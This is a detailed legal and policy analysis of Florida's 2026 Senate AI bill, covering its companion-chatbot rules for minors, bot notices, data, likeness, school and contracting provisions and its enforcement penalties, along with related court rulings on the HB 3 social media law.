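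Two trade groups whose members include Meta, TikTok and Snap, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued over HB 3 in October 2024. In June 2025 US District Judge Mark Walker issued a preliminary injunction against the law, which he thought was probably unconstitutional. Florida appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The state's lawyers argued in *Appellant's Initial Brief* (Uthmeier, DeSousa and colleagues, 2025) that the law regulates the design of platforms, not what children say on them.

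On November 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to let Florida enforce HB 3 during the appeal. Judge Branch (2025), writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, called it "a targeted law" and reasoned that children could still see social media and only lost the ability to open accounts on platforms with addictive features. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, as quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

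That was the most recent Eleventh Circuit ruling on HB 3 when the Senate voted on the AI bill in March. Attorney General James Uthmeier later gave companies 30 days to comply with the rules for children under 14 and 60 days for the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Has Edge in Argument to Enforce Social Media Age Rules*. He announced the deadlines the day before the court heard oral arguments.

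In the latest ruling, on October 14, 2026, a three-judge panel gave the state a clearer win by unanimously throwing out Walker's injunction. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that HB 3 applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed" on a platform, and that it was as likely to affect Truth Social, President Trump's network, as Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026).

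Because the law was probably neutral about content, the panel applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the panel thought HB 3 would probably pass because it protects minors from social media addiction. The case now goes back to the federal court in Tallahassee, so there is still no final judgment on whether HB 3 is constitutional. NetChoice said it was considering its options.

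In a second ruling that day, the court sent Florida's lawsuit against Snap to state court. Uthmeier had sued Snap in April 2025, alleging that it let young children open Snapchat accounts and used addictive features on them.

#### What HB 3 suggests about the AI bill

The October ruling would have helped Florida defend the AI bill. The bill was milder than HB 3 in that it banned no age group outright and let parents consent for a child of any age. If a state may protect children from compulsive scrolling, it can plausibly claim a similar interest in protecting them from dependence on a chatbot that acts like a friend.

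But the AI bill was less neutral about content. One of the three features in its definition was asking emotional questions, which concerns what a chatbot says. The exemption for video games was a bigger problem, because a game character could talk about dragons and stay exempt but would lose the exemption if it discussed mental health. A challenger could argue that the bill singled out speech by its subject. If a court agreed, it would normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

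Florida could reply that emotional questions are a design feature, like autoplay, and that the consent rule was the same whether a chatbot talked about football or politics. This is a decent defense of the definition but a weak one of the game exemption. The drafters could have reduced the risk by dropping the list of forbidden topics and requiring only that characters stick to the game.

The AI bill was also broader than HB 3. It covered 16- and 17-year-olds, whom HB 3 does not, and it applied even to platforms that children did not use heavily. A small app with a few hundred teenage users who spent little time on it would have had the same duties as Character.AI. A judge who approved HB 3 because it was targeted might be less comfortable with a bill this broad.

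An industry group might still have struggled to get the whole bill struck down in advance. On October 15, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that requires platforms to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for users under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that a challenger who wants to void an entire law must show that it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice had not even given the court a full list of its members that the law covered.

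A challenger to the AI bill would have had an even harder task, because so many kinds of chatbot might have met the definition. The bill's vagueness could have protected it at this early stage. A single company could still have challenged the rules as they applied to its own product.

Courts elsewhere have not settled the question. MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting teenagers' use of social media, and that NetChoice asked it to reconsider in July 2026. On October 28 the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear a case that the same two trade groups had brought against Texas, and it vacated a panel's July opinion. The order, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), does not give reasons.

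### Forced reminders

The Constitution also limits a government's power to make people speak, and Martinez listed compelled speech among the open questions about the bill. The dispute over HB 3 offers little guidance on that question because it was about accounts.

Since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally let states require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. "This chatbot is not human" is such a fact, so that part of the notice would probably have survived a legal challenge. "Take a break" is advice rather than a fact, and a company could have argued that it should not have to tell its customers every hour to stop using its product. Florida could have answered that the message is short and similar to a health warning. If a court disagreed, the state could have removed that line and kept the rest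 of the notice.

### Age checks for adults

A platform cannot reliably identify minors without also checking adults, so opponents of HB 3 argue that such laws restrict everyone. NetChoice describes the result as "mandated I.D.'s for the internet". In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Tilley and Eidelman (2025) raised concerns about the burden on adults on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups. The worry may be greater for companion chatbots, because an adult who has to show a driver's license might hesitate to discuss a divorce or a drinking problem.

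The Supreme Court has been less sympathetic to this argument. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. The case is only a partial match, because states may keep pornography from minors entirely, whereas most of what a companion chatbot produces is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

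SB 482 did not require anyone to show an ID, but a company facing penalties for recklessness might have decided to check everyone anyway. The social media section of HB 3 does not prescribe a method for checking age either, yet *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as imposing age verification. Specifying a method in SB 482 would also have given legislators a chance to limit what companies did with the documents they collected. Anonymous checks like those in Florida's pornography law would have given adults more privacy than having no rule on the method.

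### Teenagers' privacy from their parents

A parent's right to copies of every conversation was the same for a 7-year-old as for a 17-year-old. It covered past conversations too, so a parent who approved an existing account could have read what a teenager wrote before the parent knew the account existed. The bill did not require the platform to tell the teenager. It also made no exception for a child who had written about being abused by that parent, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it.

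The bill's supporters had a strong reply, which was that parents are responsible for their children and the bill did not require any parent to read anything. A right to copies would have helped a parent in Megan Garcia's position, if that parent had consented to the account.

But most of the protections, including time limits and self-harm alerts, did not require full transcripts. The legislature could have given parents of older teenagers the alerts and a summary of use, and reserved full transcripts for parents of younger children or for emergencies. Teenagers who expect a parent to read everything may also lie about their age to get an adult account, and would then lose the alerts.

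Under the bill, a teenager could keep conversations private only by closing the account. The platform then had to terminate the account within five business days, and had to delete the personal information. The bill set no deadline for giving parents copies of the conversations, so a teenager who acted quickly might have erased them before a parent could see them.

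## The Senate's bill of March 2026 on bots, personal data, likenesses, schools and state contracts

Besides companion chatbots, the Senate-passed bill covered ordinary bots, personal data, AI-made likenesses, classroom software and government purchases. These provisions would have applied to many businesses that do not think of themselves as AI companies.

### Notices from bots

Section 501.9985 of the Florida Senate's text required anyone who operated a bot to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least once an hour after that, that they were not talking with a human. A "user" was anyone, adult or child, who lived in Florida and went online. The rule therefore covered new arrivals immediately, while the companion chatbot rules covered them only after six months.

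The definition of a bot did not mention AI, so even a simple program that offers prewritten answers would have counted. An operator was anyone who owned or ran a bot, or otherwise made one available to people in the state. If a bank rented its chatbot from a software firm, both would probably have been operators.

The companion chatbot rules exempted customer-service bots, but the bot rule did not. If a customer opened her bank's support chatbot at 9:00, the bank would have had to show her a notice at the start and another by 10:00 if she was still in the chat.

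The bank could not have relied on its usual exemption either. The attorney general's office would have enforced the rule through Florida's consumer-protection act, which generally does not apply to banks and insurers that other agencies already regulate, according to the Florida Senate's April staff analysis. Section 501.9985 would have removed that exemption for this rule, while the companion chatbot section would have kept it.

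The notice would have been easy to add, since many support bots already introduce themselves as virtual assistants. But support chats often pass back and forth between a bot and an employee, and an hourly notice would be false if it appeared while the employee was typing. It is also unclear whether a chat still counts as one with a bot if an employee reads and approves every reply the bot drafts.

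The bill did not define "interaction" either. If a pharmacy's bot texted a refill reminder on Monday and the customer answered on Wednesday, that could be one interaction or two. Someone who only reads a bot's posts on a social network may not be interacting with it. The attorney general's office could have settled such questions by writing rules.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the two trade groups that sued over HB 3, objected to the bill's definitions in a January letter. CCIA (2026) argued that the definitions would cover customer service chat, workplace software and educational platforms. According to WUWF (2026), the association also listed accessibility and moderation tools, and complained that the bill treated all of these as "functionally equivalent".

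That overstates the problem, because the bill set much heavier duties for companion chatbots than for other bots. The February exemption for internal bots also dealt with part of the complaint about workplace software. But the association was right that the bot rule covered a lot of harmless software. Leek told the Senate in March that companion chatbots are not the bots that answer "a routine question on a website", according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026). This is a fair defense of the companion chatbot rules, but the notice rule did apply to those routine bots.

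A better defense is that the duty was light and not unusual. Senate staff said that Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah had recently required companies to disclose certain information to consumers who interact with AI.

### Personal data

Section 501.9986 barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless the information was deidentified. A company holding deidentified data also had to:

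- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody could associate the data with a user
- keep and use the data only in that form, and not try to reidentify it except to test its own methods
- require anyone who received the data, by contract, to follow the same section
- set up business processes to prevent accidental release

The drafters took these duties almost word for word from the Florida Digital Bill of Rights of 2023. They left out the duty to monitor whether recipients keep their contractual promises.

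They also left out that law's $1 billion revenue threshold, so even a small start-up could not have sold an advertising broker its users' conversations with their names attached. Removing the names might not have been enough, because a user can be identified by other details she mentions, such as being the only female firefighter in a small Panhandle town. Several members of the Florida Bar's task force wanted the state to adopt a national deidentification standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, but the Senate kept its own definition.

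#### Who counts as an AI company

The bill's definition of an AI technology company included businesses that make AI, businesses that collect data for AI products, and any business or organization, however small, that "implements artificial intelligence technology". The quoted phrase was already in the December text and remained after the February rewrite.

A clinic in Ocala with two doctors, for example, might buy scheduling software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Because the software makes predictions toward a goal that people have set, it would be AI under the bill, and the clinic would have implemented it. A patient who booked through the clinic's website would be a user. After her visit, the clinic would send her name, policy number and diagnosis to her insurer to get paid.

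The clinic has now disclosed personal information, which it could not have deidentified first because the insurer has to know whose bill it is paying. The scheduler had nothing to do with the disclosure, but the rule did not require any connection between a company's AI and the data it shared.

The Senate-passed bill's exception for disclosures "specifically authorized by federal law" would probably have protected the clinic. Federal health-privacy rules let doctors share patients' information with insurers for payment, and a court would probably find that permission specific enough, though it is arguably too general. Leek apparently added the exception on the Senate floor on March 4. The committee's version seems to have had no similar exception, so under that text the clinic could have broken the law every time it billed an insurer.

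Other small businesses would still have had a problem. A florist who uses AI to forecast orders has to give a courier each recipient's name and address. Someone who receives flowers as a gift may not be a "user" of the shop's site, but a customer who orders flowers for herself clearly is, and no federal law specifically authorizes the florist to pass on her address.

Her consent would not have helped, because the rule had no exception for disclosures that a customer had requested. It also had no exception for contractors or for records that state law requires a business to hand over. The 2023 law is more workable on this point because it lets consumers opt out of the sale of their data and has a separate category for companies that process data on another company's behalf.

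The word "disclose" caused most of the trouble. DeSantis had asked the legislature to stop companies from selling identifiable data, and a ban on sales alone would have let the clinic and the florist do their work. The drafters could also have limited the rule to data that a company collects through an AI product.

The bill also left "personal information" undefined. The Bar's task force had suggested borrowing the definition in Florida's law on the criminal use of personal identification information, which includes names, email addresses, fingerprints and medical records.

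A judge might have read the rule more narrowly, perhaps by deciding that "users" meant users of the company's AI. Only the attorney general's office could have enforced the rule, and it would have been very unlikely to pursue a small business such as a florist. But the business would still have depended on that office's restraint, and its lawyer could not have said that it was complying with the law.

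The CCIA warned that the bill's broad treatment of different tools would encourage companies to scale back features or leave the state, according to The Capitolist's *Tech industry group urges Florida lawmakers to reject AI Bill of Rights*. Its state policy manager, Tom Mann, also objected to companies having to follow different rules in different states. Leek agreed that sweeping AI regulation should be national but thought these protections could not wait for Congress, WFSU (2026) reported in January. That is a reasonable answer to Mann's objection, but it does not explain why the definition had to be so broad.

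### AI-made likenesses

Section 540.08 of the Florida Statutes already forbids the commercial use of a person's likeness without consent. The bill would have added a parallel rule for any name, portrait, photograph, image or other likeness "created through generative artificial intelligence". Nobody could have published or otherwise publicly used one for trade, advertising or another commercial purpose without the person's express written or oral consent.

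Suppose a mattress store in Tampa runs an ad showing an AI-made copy of a local weather presenter on one of its beds, without her permission. The bill would have let her sue, but she probably already can, because existing law seems to cover computer-made images.

The new rule might not have helped if the store had copied only her voice for a radio ad. The bill's definition of generative AI included audio, but its list of what people could protect did not mention voices, so she would have had to argue that a voice is an "other likeness". Tennessee added voices to its own likeness law in 2024. Florida could have done the same in a few words, which would have been more useful than repeating the existing rule for AI.

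Like the old rule, the new one would have covered only commercial uses. It would not have covered a student who makes a humiliating fake picture of a classmate and shares it for free. It also might not have covered AI-made actors in films, because the bill used the old rule's phrase "commercial purpose". In 2005 the Florida Supreme Court decided, in a case about *The Perfect Storm*, that this phrase does not cover films and other publications that do not directly promote a product or service.

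#### Consent for the dead and for children

The bill applied the existing rules on dead people's likenesses to those made with AI. If the dead person had authorized someone in writing to license their likeness, that licensee could consent to its use. Otherwise the surviving spouse or any one of the surviving children could consent alone, so a singer's son could approve an AI-made commercial over his sisters' objections. If the singer left no licensee, spouse or children, nobody could consent to the use or sue over it.

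This protection ends 40 years after a person's death. Jim Morrison, the singer of the Doors, was born in Melbourne, Florida, and died in 1971, so his ended in 2011. An advertiser could make a new Morrison performance without violating this section, though other laws might prohibit it.

The bill seems to have left out parental consent for living children by mistake, an odd omission given its focus on parents' rights. Under current law, a parent or guardian gives consent for any minor. The bill would have deleted that sentence and expressly let a parent or guardian consent only for the minor child of someone who had died. For an AI-made image of a living nine-year-old actor, the section listed only the child and anyone the child had authorized in writing as able to consent. Another Florida law lets courts approve minors' endorsement contracts, and general guardianship rules might have filled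 the rest of the gap.

#### News reports

Current law exempts genuine news reports that do not use the likeness for advertising. The bill kept this exemption and added one for AI-made likenesses in news reports that contain "a clear acknowledgement of speculation" about whether the material is authentic.

It is unclear how the two exemptions fit together. The first does not exclude AI-made images, so the second may have been unnecessary. But courts try to give every clause some effect, and a judge might have decided that a news report with an AI-made image had to meet the second test. The word "speculation" would then have caused trouble for a newspaper that printed a fake endorsement by the governor to expose it, because the newspaper would have known the endorsement was fake and would not have been speculating.

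The risk to newspapers was probably small, because ordinary reporting is not a commercial use. The bill also kept a separate protection for news outlets that run a paid advertisement without knowing that the advertiser lacked consent. A court can order them to stop running the advertisement but cannot make them pay damages.

### AI in schools

Florida school districts have adopted AI at different speeds. Miami-Dade's public schools use Google's Gemini for 100,000 high school students and teachers, while Pasco County says it uses AI to help staff identify what students need. Senate staff listed Gemini, Khanmigo, Canva and Microsoft Copilot as the tools students use most. Fewer than a quarter of districts explicitly mention AI in their student codes of conduct, according to a University of Florida analysis cited by the Miami Herald, and the codes that mention it focus mainly on cheating.

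The bill would have given all schools the same basic rules in a new section, 1006.1495. They applied to public and private schools and, as RumbergerKirk's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* notes, to providers of the state's voluntary prekindergarten program. Schools could not give students access to an "artificial intelligence instructional tool" before sixth grade, with three exceptions:

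- school staff direct and supervise the use
- a student who is learning English needs the tool for translation or similar support
- a student with a documented disability needs it for accommodations or similar support

The first exception removed much of the ban. A third-grade teacher could still have had a whole class use an AI reading program, but could not have sent the children home with logins to use it on their own. Since 2024 Florida has supported tutoring for kindergarten through fifth grade that includes automated software, and schools would have had to check whether any of that software was AI that children used unsupervised.

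The bill required schools to notify a minor's parents before giving the student a login, whatever the student's grade. The notice had to name the tool, explain its purpose and general use, and tell parents how to refuse it or view the account. If a parent refused, a public school had to provide another activity that met a comparable requirement, without penalizing the student. Private schools had to allow the refusal but did not have to provide an alternative.

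Parents could also see what was in the account. The company behind the tool could either give them a read-only login or provide the information within 30 days of a written request. It did not have to create or keep transcripts that it would not otherwise have kept, so a parent might have seen a list of completed exercises but not what a tutor had told her daughter. This right was weaker than the one for companion chatbots, where a consenting parent could get copies of every conversation.

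If a seventh-grade teacher in Miami wanted her class to use an AI tutor for fractions, the school would write to the parents. If two refused, the teacher would have to find those students another way to learn and practice fractions, which is manageable. But the definition covered any educational software that "uses" AI, including machine learning, so it would also cover a word processor with built-in AI, which would be harder to replace if the class used it every day. Read literally, the definition could include a grammar checker.

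To protect children from software that acts like a friend, the definition excluded tools designed to meet a student's social needs, simulate friendship or use humanlike features to keep the student interacting. But the limit before sixth grade, the notices and the opt-out applied only to tools that met the definition, so a cartoon tutor that urged a second grader to stay for one more puzzle would have been exempt from all three. If the tutor also remembered the child and asked about her feelings, it might have counted as a companion chatbot and required a parent's consent. Without those features, it could have been covered by neither set of rules.

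#### The argument over opting out

Senator Grall's stricter amendment, published by the Florida Senate (2026), would have barred schools from using AI instructional tools or giving students access to them before sixth grade, with no exceptions. In later grades, a student could have used one only if a parent had opted in.

She told the Senate on March 4 that busy parents might overlook a notice. Software that collects sensitive information about children and can influence them, she argued, should require more than the usual consent. "We can't treat this like all of the other opt-outs", she said, according to *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* (Russon, 2026). Florida already lets parents opt out of lessons on reproductive health and disease, and of data collection by school districts.

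Leek was also worried about inattentive parents, but that led him to favor an opt-out. He said students with disabilities and students learning English were the groups using AI in schools now, and that they might lose it if their parents never returned a form. The Senate adopted his substitute, which combined the sixth-grade limit with the three exceptions and the opt-out. The bill passed 35–2, with only Grall and Senator Don Gaetz voting against it.

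Leek and Grall disagreed about what should happen when a parent does not respond. Leek's concern is strong for a student who needs translation to follow a lesson. It is weaker for everyone else, as his own substitute showed by making exceptions for English learners and students with disabilities. The Senate could have required parents to opt in for most students and used an opt-out for those two groups. That would have met most of Grall's objection without taking support from the students Leek worried about.

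Florida law already covers some of Grall's concern about data. It bars companies that run online services for schools from selling students' information or using it for targeted advertising. It does not address her other worry, that AI might influence a child directly.

### Government contracts

The last set of rules would have expanded section 287.138, the 2023 law on public contracts with firms tied to China, Russia and the other foreign countries of concern. That law applies only if a contract gives the firm access to people's personal identifying information. The bill would have removed this condition for AI.

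The bill would have barred government bodies from knowingly buying AI from a company if the government of a listed country owned or controlled it, or if it was organized or had its main place of business in one. Under the existing statute, the Florida Senate's *Contracting with entities of foreign countries of concern prohibited* (2025), anyone with 25% of a company's votes or profits is presumed to control it. For example, a county could not have bought software to predict pump failures at its sewage plant from a company based in Shenzhen, even if that company made the best offer. The 2023 law allows this purchase because the software would handle no personal information.

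From July 1, 2026, every bidder offering AI would also have had to sign an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that none of this applied to it. The 2023 law already requires such an affidavit for contracts involving personal information. The new requirement would have applied even if AI was only "a portion or an option" of what the government was buying, as it is in much ordinary office software.

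It also had no minimum price. Florida's ban on contracts with companies that boycott Israel starts at $100,000, and some of its other vendor bans start at $1 million. Under the bill, a small parks district would have needed an affidavit before contracting for a photo editor with an AI feature. An affidavit is little work for a large supplier, but collecting one for every such purchase would have been a nuisance for a small office.

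The rule on renewals was even wider. It barred government bodies from renewing "a contract" with any company that met the criteria, without limiting the ban to AI contracts. Read literally, it would have stopped a city from renewing a lease on office chairs from a Chinese company. Senate staff described the April version as limited to AI contracts, which is probably what the drafters originally meant.

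The ban still left simple ways to sell Chinese AI to the state. A company in Texas could have run DeepSeek's freely available models on its own servers and truthfully sworn that it had no ties to China. A Delaware company with private Chinese owners could have sworn the same, as long as its main office was in the United States and the Chinese government did not control it. If the purpose was to keep public data away from the Chinese government, the first case may not matter much, because the data would stay in Texas. But DeSantis had asked agencies to stop using Chinese AI tools altogether, and the bill would not have achieved that.

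Legislators had a model for closing the reseller gap in HB 905, a separate bill on foreign influence. According to the Florida Legislature's summary, an early version would have stopped government bodies from buying information technology through a third-party seller if a "foreign source of concern" had designed, manufactured or assembled it. That would probably have covered the Texas company. The version that both chambers passed, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to foreign influence* (2026), did not change section 287.138.

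## Penalties and enforcement in the Senate's bill

The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026) would have made the attorney general's office the only enforcer of its rules on bots and personal data, and the main enforcer of its rules on minors and companion chatbots. Breaking any of these rules would have been a deceptive or unfair trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation plus the state's legal costs. No violation would have been a crime, though the attorney general proposed criminal penalties after the bill failed.

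The attorney general's office could also have used the ordinary remedies of Florida's consumer-protection act, such as asking a court to stop a practice or to make a company pay consumers' losses. Local state attorneys can enforce that act too, according to Florida Senate staff, but the bill reserved these cases for the attorney general's office.

### Who could sue, and for how much

| Rules | Fault required | Most the state could collect | Private lawsuits under the bill |
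|---|---|---|---|
| Minors and companion chatbots | Knowing or reckless violation | $50,000 per violation, and possibly punitive damages | Up to $10,000 for the minor, plus court costs and attorney fees |
| Notices from bots | None | $50,000 per violation | None |
| Personal data | None | $50,000 per violation | None |

Only a minor account holder could claim up to $10,000 under the bill, usually through a parent. Parents could not have sued under the bill for their own distress. The $10,000 limit applied only to claims under the bill, so a family could have sought much more in an ordinary negligence suit.

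The minor would have had one year to sue, starting when "the complainant" knew or should have known of the violation. The bill did not specify whether "the complainant" meant the child or the parent. A 10-year-old is unlikely to know that the law requires a chatbot to tell her to take a break, even if she knows that it never did.

The bill allowed punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate anyone, if a platform's violation was part of "a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct". It did not specify an amount or how many violations made a pattern. The provision was in the subsection on the attorney general's lawsuits, which suggests that minors could not have asked for punitive damages in their own suits under the bill.

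### Two standards of fault

A company is reckless, roughly, if it ignores an obvious risk that it is breaking the rules. In its January letter, CCIA objected that the bill did not define "knowing or reckless" and called the standard "highly subjective". But courts regularly use both terms, as does HB 3, the 2024 social media law.

The bot and data rules did not require fault, so a company could be penalized for an honest mistake. The ordinary consumer-protection act is more lenient. Under the Florida Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), the state can collect only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair, deceptive or against the rules, and the usual maximum is $10,000 per violation.

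As a result, the state would have had less to prove against a pet shop whose bot lacked a notice than against a companion app that admitted a 12-year-old without her parents' consent. The maximum penalty was the same for both. The difference in what the state had to prove makes some sense, because a company can check whether its bot shows a notice but cannot always tell how old a user is. That reason does not justify the standard for the data rules, which were so broad that a business might have broken them without realizing they applied to it.

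The drafters may simply have kept the standards of the laws they copied. The Florida Senate's *Social media use for minors* (2024), the relevant section of HB 3, penalizes knowing or reckless violations. The Florida Senate's *Enforcement and implementation by the Department of Legal Affairs* (2025), part of the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, penalizes any violation.

### The two sections that the bill switched off

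Under the bill, sections 501.211 and 501.212 of the consumer-protection act would not have applied to actions brought under the bot and data rules. Section 501.211, set out in the Florida Senate's *Other individual remedies* (2025), lets anyone aggrieved by a violation ask a court to declare the practice illegal and stop it, and lets anyone who has suffered a loss recover actual damages. Without that section, a customer could not have sued merely because a bot's notice was missing. She could probably still have sued under the ordinary act if a bot had falsely claimed to be human and she had lost money as a result, because the exclusion covered only actions under the bill's own rules.

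Section 501.212 lists what the act does not cover. Besides banks and insurers, the Florida Senate's *Application* (2026) exempts activities overseen by the state's utility regulator, some real-estate disputes, and claims for personal injury or death. Removing these exemptions would have let the state penalize an electric company whose billing bot displayed no notice.

It would also have made the data rules harsher. The list exempts anything that state or federal law requires, so a business that had to give customer records to a state agency could otherwise have relied on that exemption.

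The bill left sections 501.211 and 501.212 in force for the rules on minors, whereas HB 3 makes them inapplicable. This may have been an oversight. Section 501.211 would have given parents little, because only the attorney general's office could bring a trade-practice action over those rules. Section 501.212 could have caused more trouble, because if the office had sought damages for an injured child, the company could have replied that the act does not cover personal injury. That reply would have been much weaker against a civil penalty.

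### The cure period

The Senate Appropriations Committee added the cure period in February. Suppose a bicycle shop in Gainesville had forgotten to put a notice on its support bot. The process would have gone like this:

1. The attorney general's office notifies the shop in writing of the alleged violation.
2. The office decides whether to grant 45 calendar days to fix it. It may consider the number and frequency of violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and the safety of people or property.
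3. The shop adds the notice and sends proof. If the office is satisfied, it cannot sue over that violation.
4. If the shop does not fix the problem in time, the office may sue.

The office could also send a "letter of guidance", either when it granted the 45 days or after the company fixed the problem. The only content the bill specified for this letter was a warning that the company would not get another cure period.

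The bill did not define what counted as curing a violation. Adding a notice, for example, would help future customers but not those who had already used the bot. Correcting the practice would presumably have been enough, since otherwise almost no violation could have been cured. It is less clear how a companion app could have cured having sent sexual messages to a 13-year-old.

A platform could not get the 45-day cure period if it had "willfully or knowingly disregarded the account holder's age". Since the rules on minors punished only knowing or reckless violations, the cure period covered only reckless mistakes about age and violations unrelated to age, such as never giving a consenting mother a way to limit her son's hours. Curing a violation would have protected the platform only from the attorney general's office, and the son could still have sued for damages.

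### NIST and ISO 42001 as evidence

After receiving a notice, a company could have offered evidence that it managed its AI responsibly. The bill referred to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It separated the two with only a comma, as if they were one document, so it is unclear whether a company would have had to follow both.

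The evidence a company could submit depended on the accusation. A platform accused of not doing enough to block harmful material could submit chat logs, records of its parental controls, its procedures for detecting signs of harm, and proof that it had deleted data. A bot operator could show that its bot was clearly and persistently labeled. A company accused of breaking the data rules could show that it had a risk-management program with tested controls, monitoring, and audits.

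The office could consider this evidence but did not have to accept it, so none of it guaranteed protection. That seems right, because good procedures do not prove that a chatbot behaved well with a particular child. Such procedures also favor large companies, since a small business such as a bicycle shop is unlikely to have an AI risk-management program.

### Subpoenas

The office could have questioned witnesses under oath and subpoenaed documents if a complaint or its own inquiry gave it reason to suspect a violation. A company would have had at least five business days to ask a court to narrow or cancel a subpoena. If the documents were outside Florida, the company could have let the state's representatives inspect them there.

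The office's subpoena power might have helped in a case like Sewell Setzer's, in which his mother said Character.AI withheld his last messages as trade secrets. The office could have subpoenaed the messages without waiting for her to sue, but the company could still have raised the trade-secret objection in court.

A court could have ordered a witness who feared self-incrimination to testify anyway. Prosecutors could not then have used the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that witness in a criminal case other than one for perjury.

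Anyone who skipped a hearing to obstruct an investigation, or who hid, destroyed or falsified evidence, would have faced a penalty of up to $5,000 a week plus legal costs. The penalty could have reached $260,000 a year, which a large company might willingly pay to hide something more damaging. A court order to comply would have been the stronger threat, because defying one can lead to contempt proceedings.

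### An illustration: 200 accounts without consent

If a platform knowingly opened accounts for 200 Florida minors without parental consent, and each account counted as one violation, the state could seek up to $10 million in civil penalties (200 × $50,000). The minors could seek up to $2 million in total (200 × $10,000). Legal costs and any punitive damages would be extra. The platform would get no cure period because it knew the users' ages.

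But the bill did not define how to count violations. If a court treated the platform's decision to skip consent as a single violation, the maximum state penalty would fall to $50,000. If the platform had also left out the required reminders, the maximum could be far higher. For example, if each child opened one chat a day for 30 days and never saw a reminder, the 6,000 missing reminders, counted separately, would carry a maximum penalty of $300 million.

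The actual amounts would probably be much lower. The $50,000 and $10,000 figures are maximums, and many families would never sue.

The bicycle shop's maximum penalty would also have depended on how violations were counted. If 300 customers had used its bot without a notice and each chat counted as a violation, the maximum would have been $15 million, more than the $10 million for the platform's 200 accounts. The owner would probably have added the notice, sent a screenshot within the 45 days and paid nothing, but the office did not have to grant the shop that time.

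### Were the penalties too heavy?

On January 9, before the Senate added the cure period, the CCIA argued that the threat of large damages and legal costs would hurt small companies and start-ups most. It asked that companies get a chance to fix good-faith mistakes before facing punitive penalties. The February rewrite offered that chance, but only at the state's discretion. In April, with the cure period in the bill, CCIA (2026) still warned of "broad regulatory burdens".

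A judge could have set a small penalty for a small firm, but the bill did not require this. The Senate could have kept the ordinary $10,000 maximum for missing bot notices and reserved $50,000 for violations that put children at risk.

The Florida Bar's Business Law Section described Florida's proposed penalties as higher than New York's, which run up to $15,000 a day, but the two are hard to compare. A four-day violation could cost $60,000 in New York, more than the Florida maximum, but a Florida court that counted every account separately could reach a much larger total. Florida's data law can be tougher than the bill, because it lets the state triple a $50,000 penalty if the violation involves a known child.

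The CCIA also predicted that platforms would bar minors altogether rather than risk liability. Many of the bill's supporters would probably have welcomed that from romantic role-play apps, but it would be a loss if a general assistant that teenagers use for homework did the same.

Its complaint about AI-made likenesses is less convincing. It feared that people could sue the makers of general-purpose tools over what customers did with them, and wanted liability to depend on actual knowledge. But the likeness rule covered those who publish, display or otherwise publicly use a likeness for commercial purposes, so supplying the software probably would not have been enough to make a company liable. A website that displayed a customer's advertisement would have been at greater risk.

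### Discretion and deterrence

The attorney general, an elected politician, would have decided which companies to pursue, which ones got 45 days to fix a violation and whether the fix was good enough. All enforcers have some discretion, and a court would still have had to approve any contested penalty. The bot and data rules provided the "regulator-led enforcement" that the CCIA itself favored over private lawsuits.

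The bill could have made that discretion easier to check by requiring the office to write rules and publish annual enforcement figures, as the Florida Digital Bill of Rights does. Instead, it allowed the office to write rules without requiring it to, and it did not require an annual report.

The opposite criticism is that a cure period weakens deterrence, because a company can ignore the law until it receives a letter. The Florida Digital Bill of Rights has a nearly identical cure period, so its record gives some idea of how enforcement of the Senate's bill might have gone. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Florida Digital Bill of Rights Annual Enforcement Report* (2025), the office received 787 complaints and inquiries in the law's first six months, July to December 2024, but filed no lawsuits and issued no penalties.

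The following year was busier. The Florida Attorney General's *Florida Digital Bill of Rights Annual Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 1,496 complaints and inquiries and 186 notices of alleged violations in 2025. The office resolved 64 of the notices without litigation, had one lawsuit in progress and again issued no penalties. It sued the streaming company Roku under the data law in October 2025, according to Berlinger and Peleg's *Florida enters the privacy enforcement realm* (2025).

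These figures do not show whether cure periods work. The 64 resolved notices may mean that companies fixed problems quickly, or that they had little reason to act before receiving one. The report does not specify how many companies received 45 days or what they changed. The AI bill would have had a stronger deterrent for companion chatbots because minors could sue, whereas the 2023 data law allows no private lawsuits. For bots and personal data, the bill would have relied on much the same system as that law.

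### The cost to the state

The attorney general's office asked for $987,062 to hire four attorneys and two financial investigators, according to the Florida Senate staff's February analysis, but the bill did not appropriate the money. The new employees would have screened complaints, investigated new technologies, written rules and taken companies to court.

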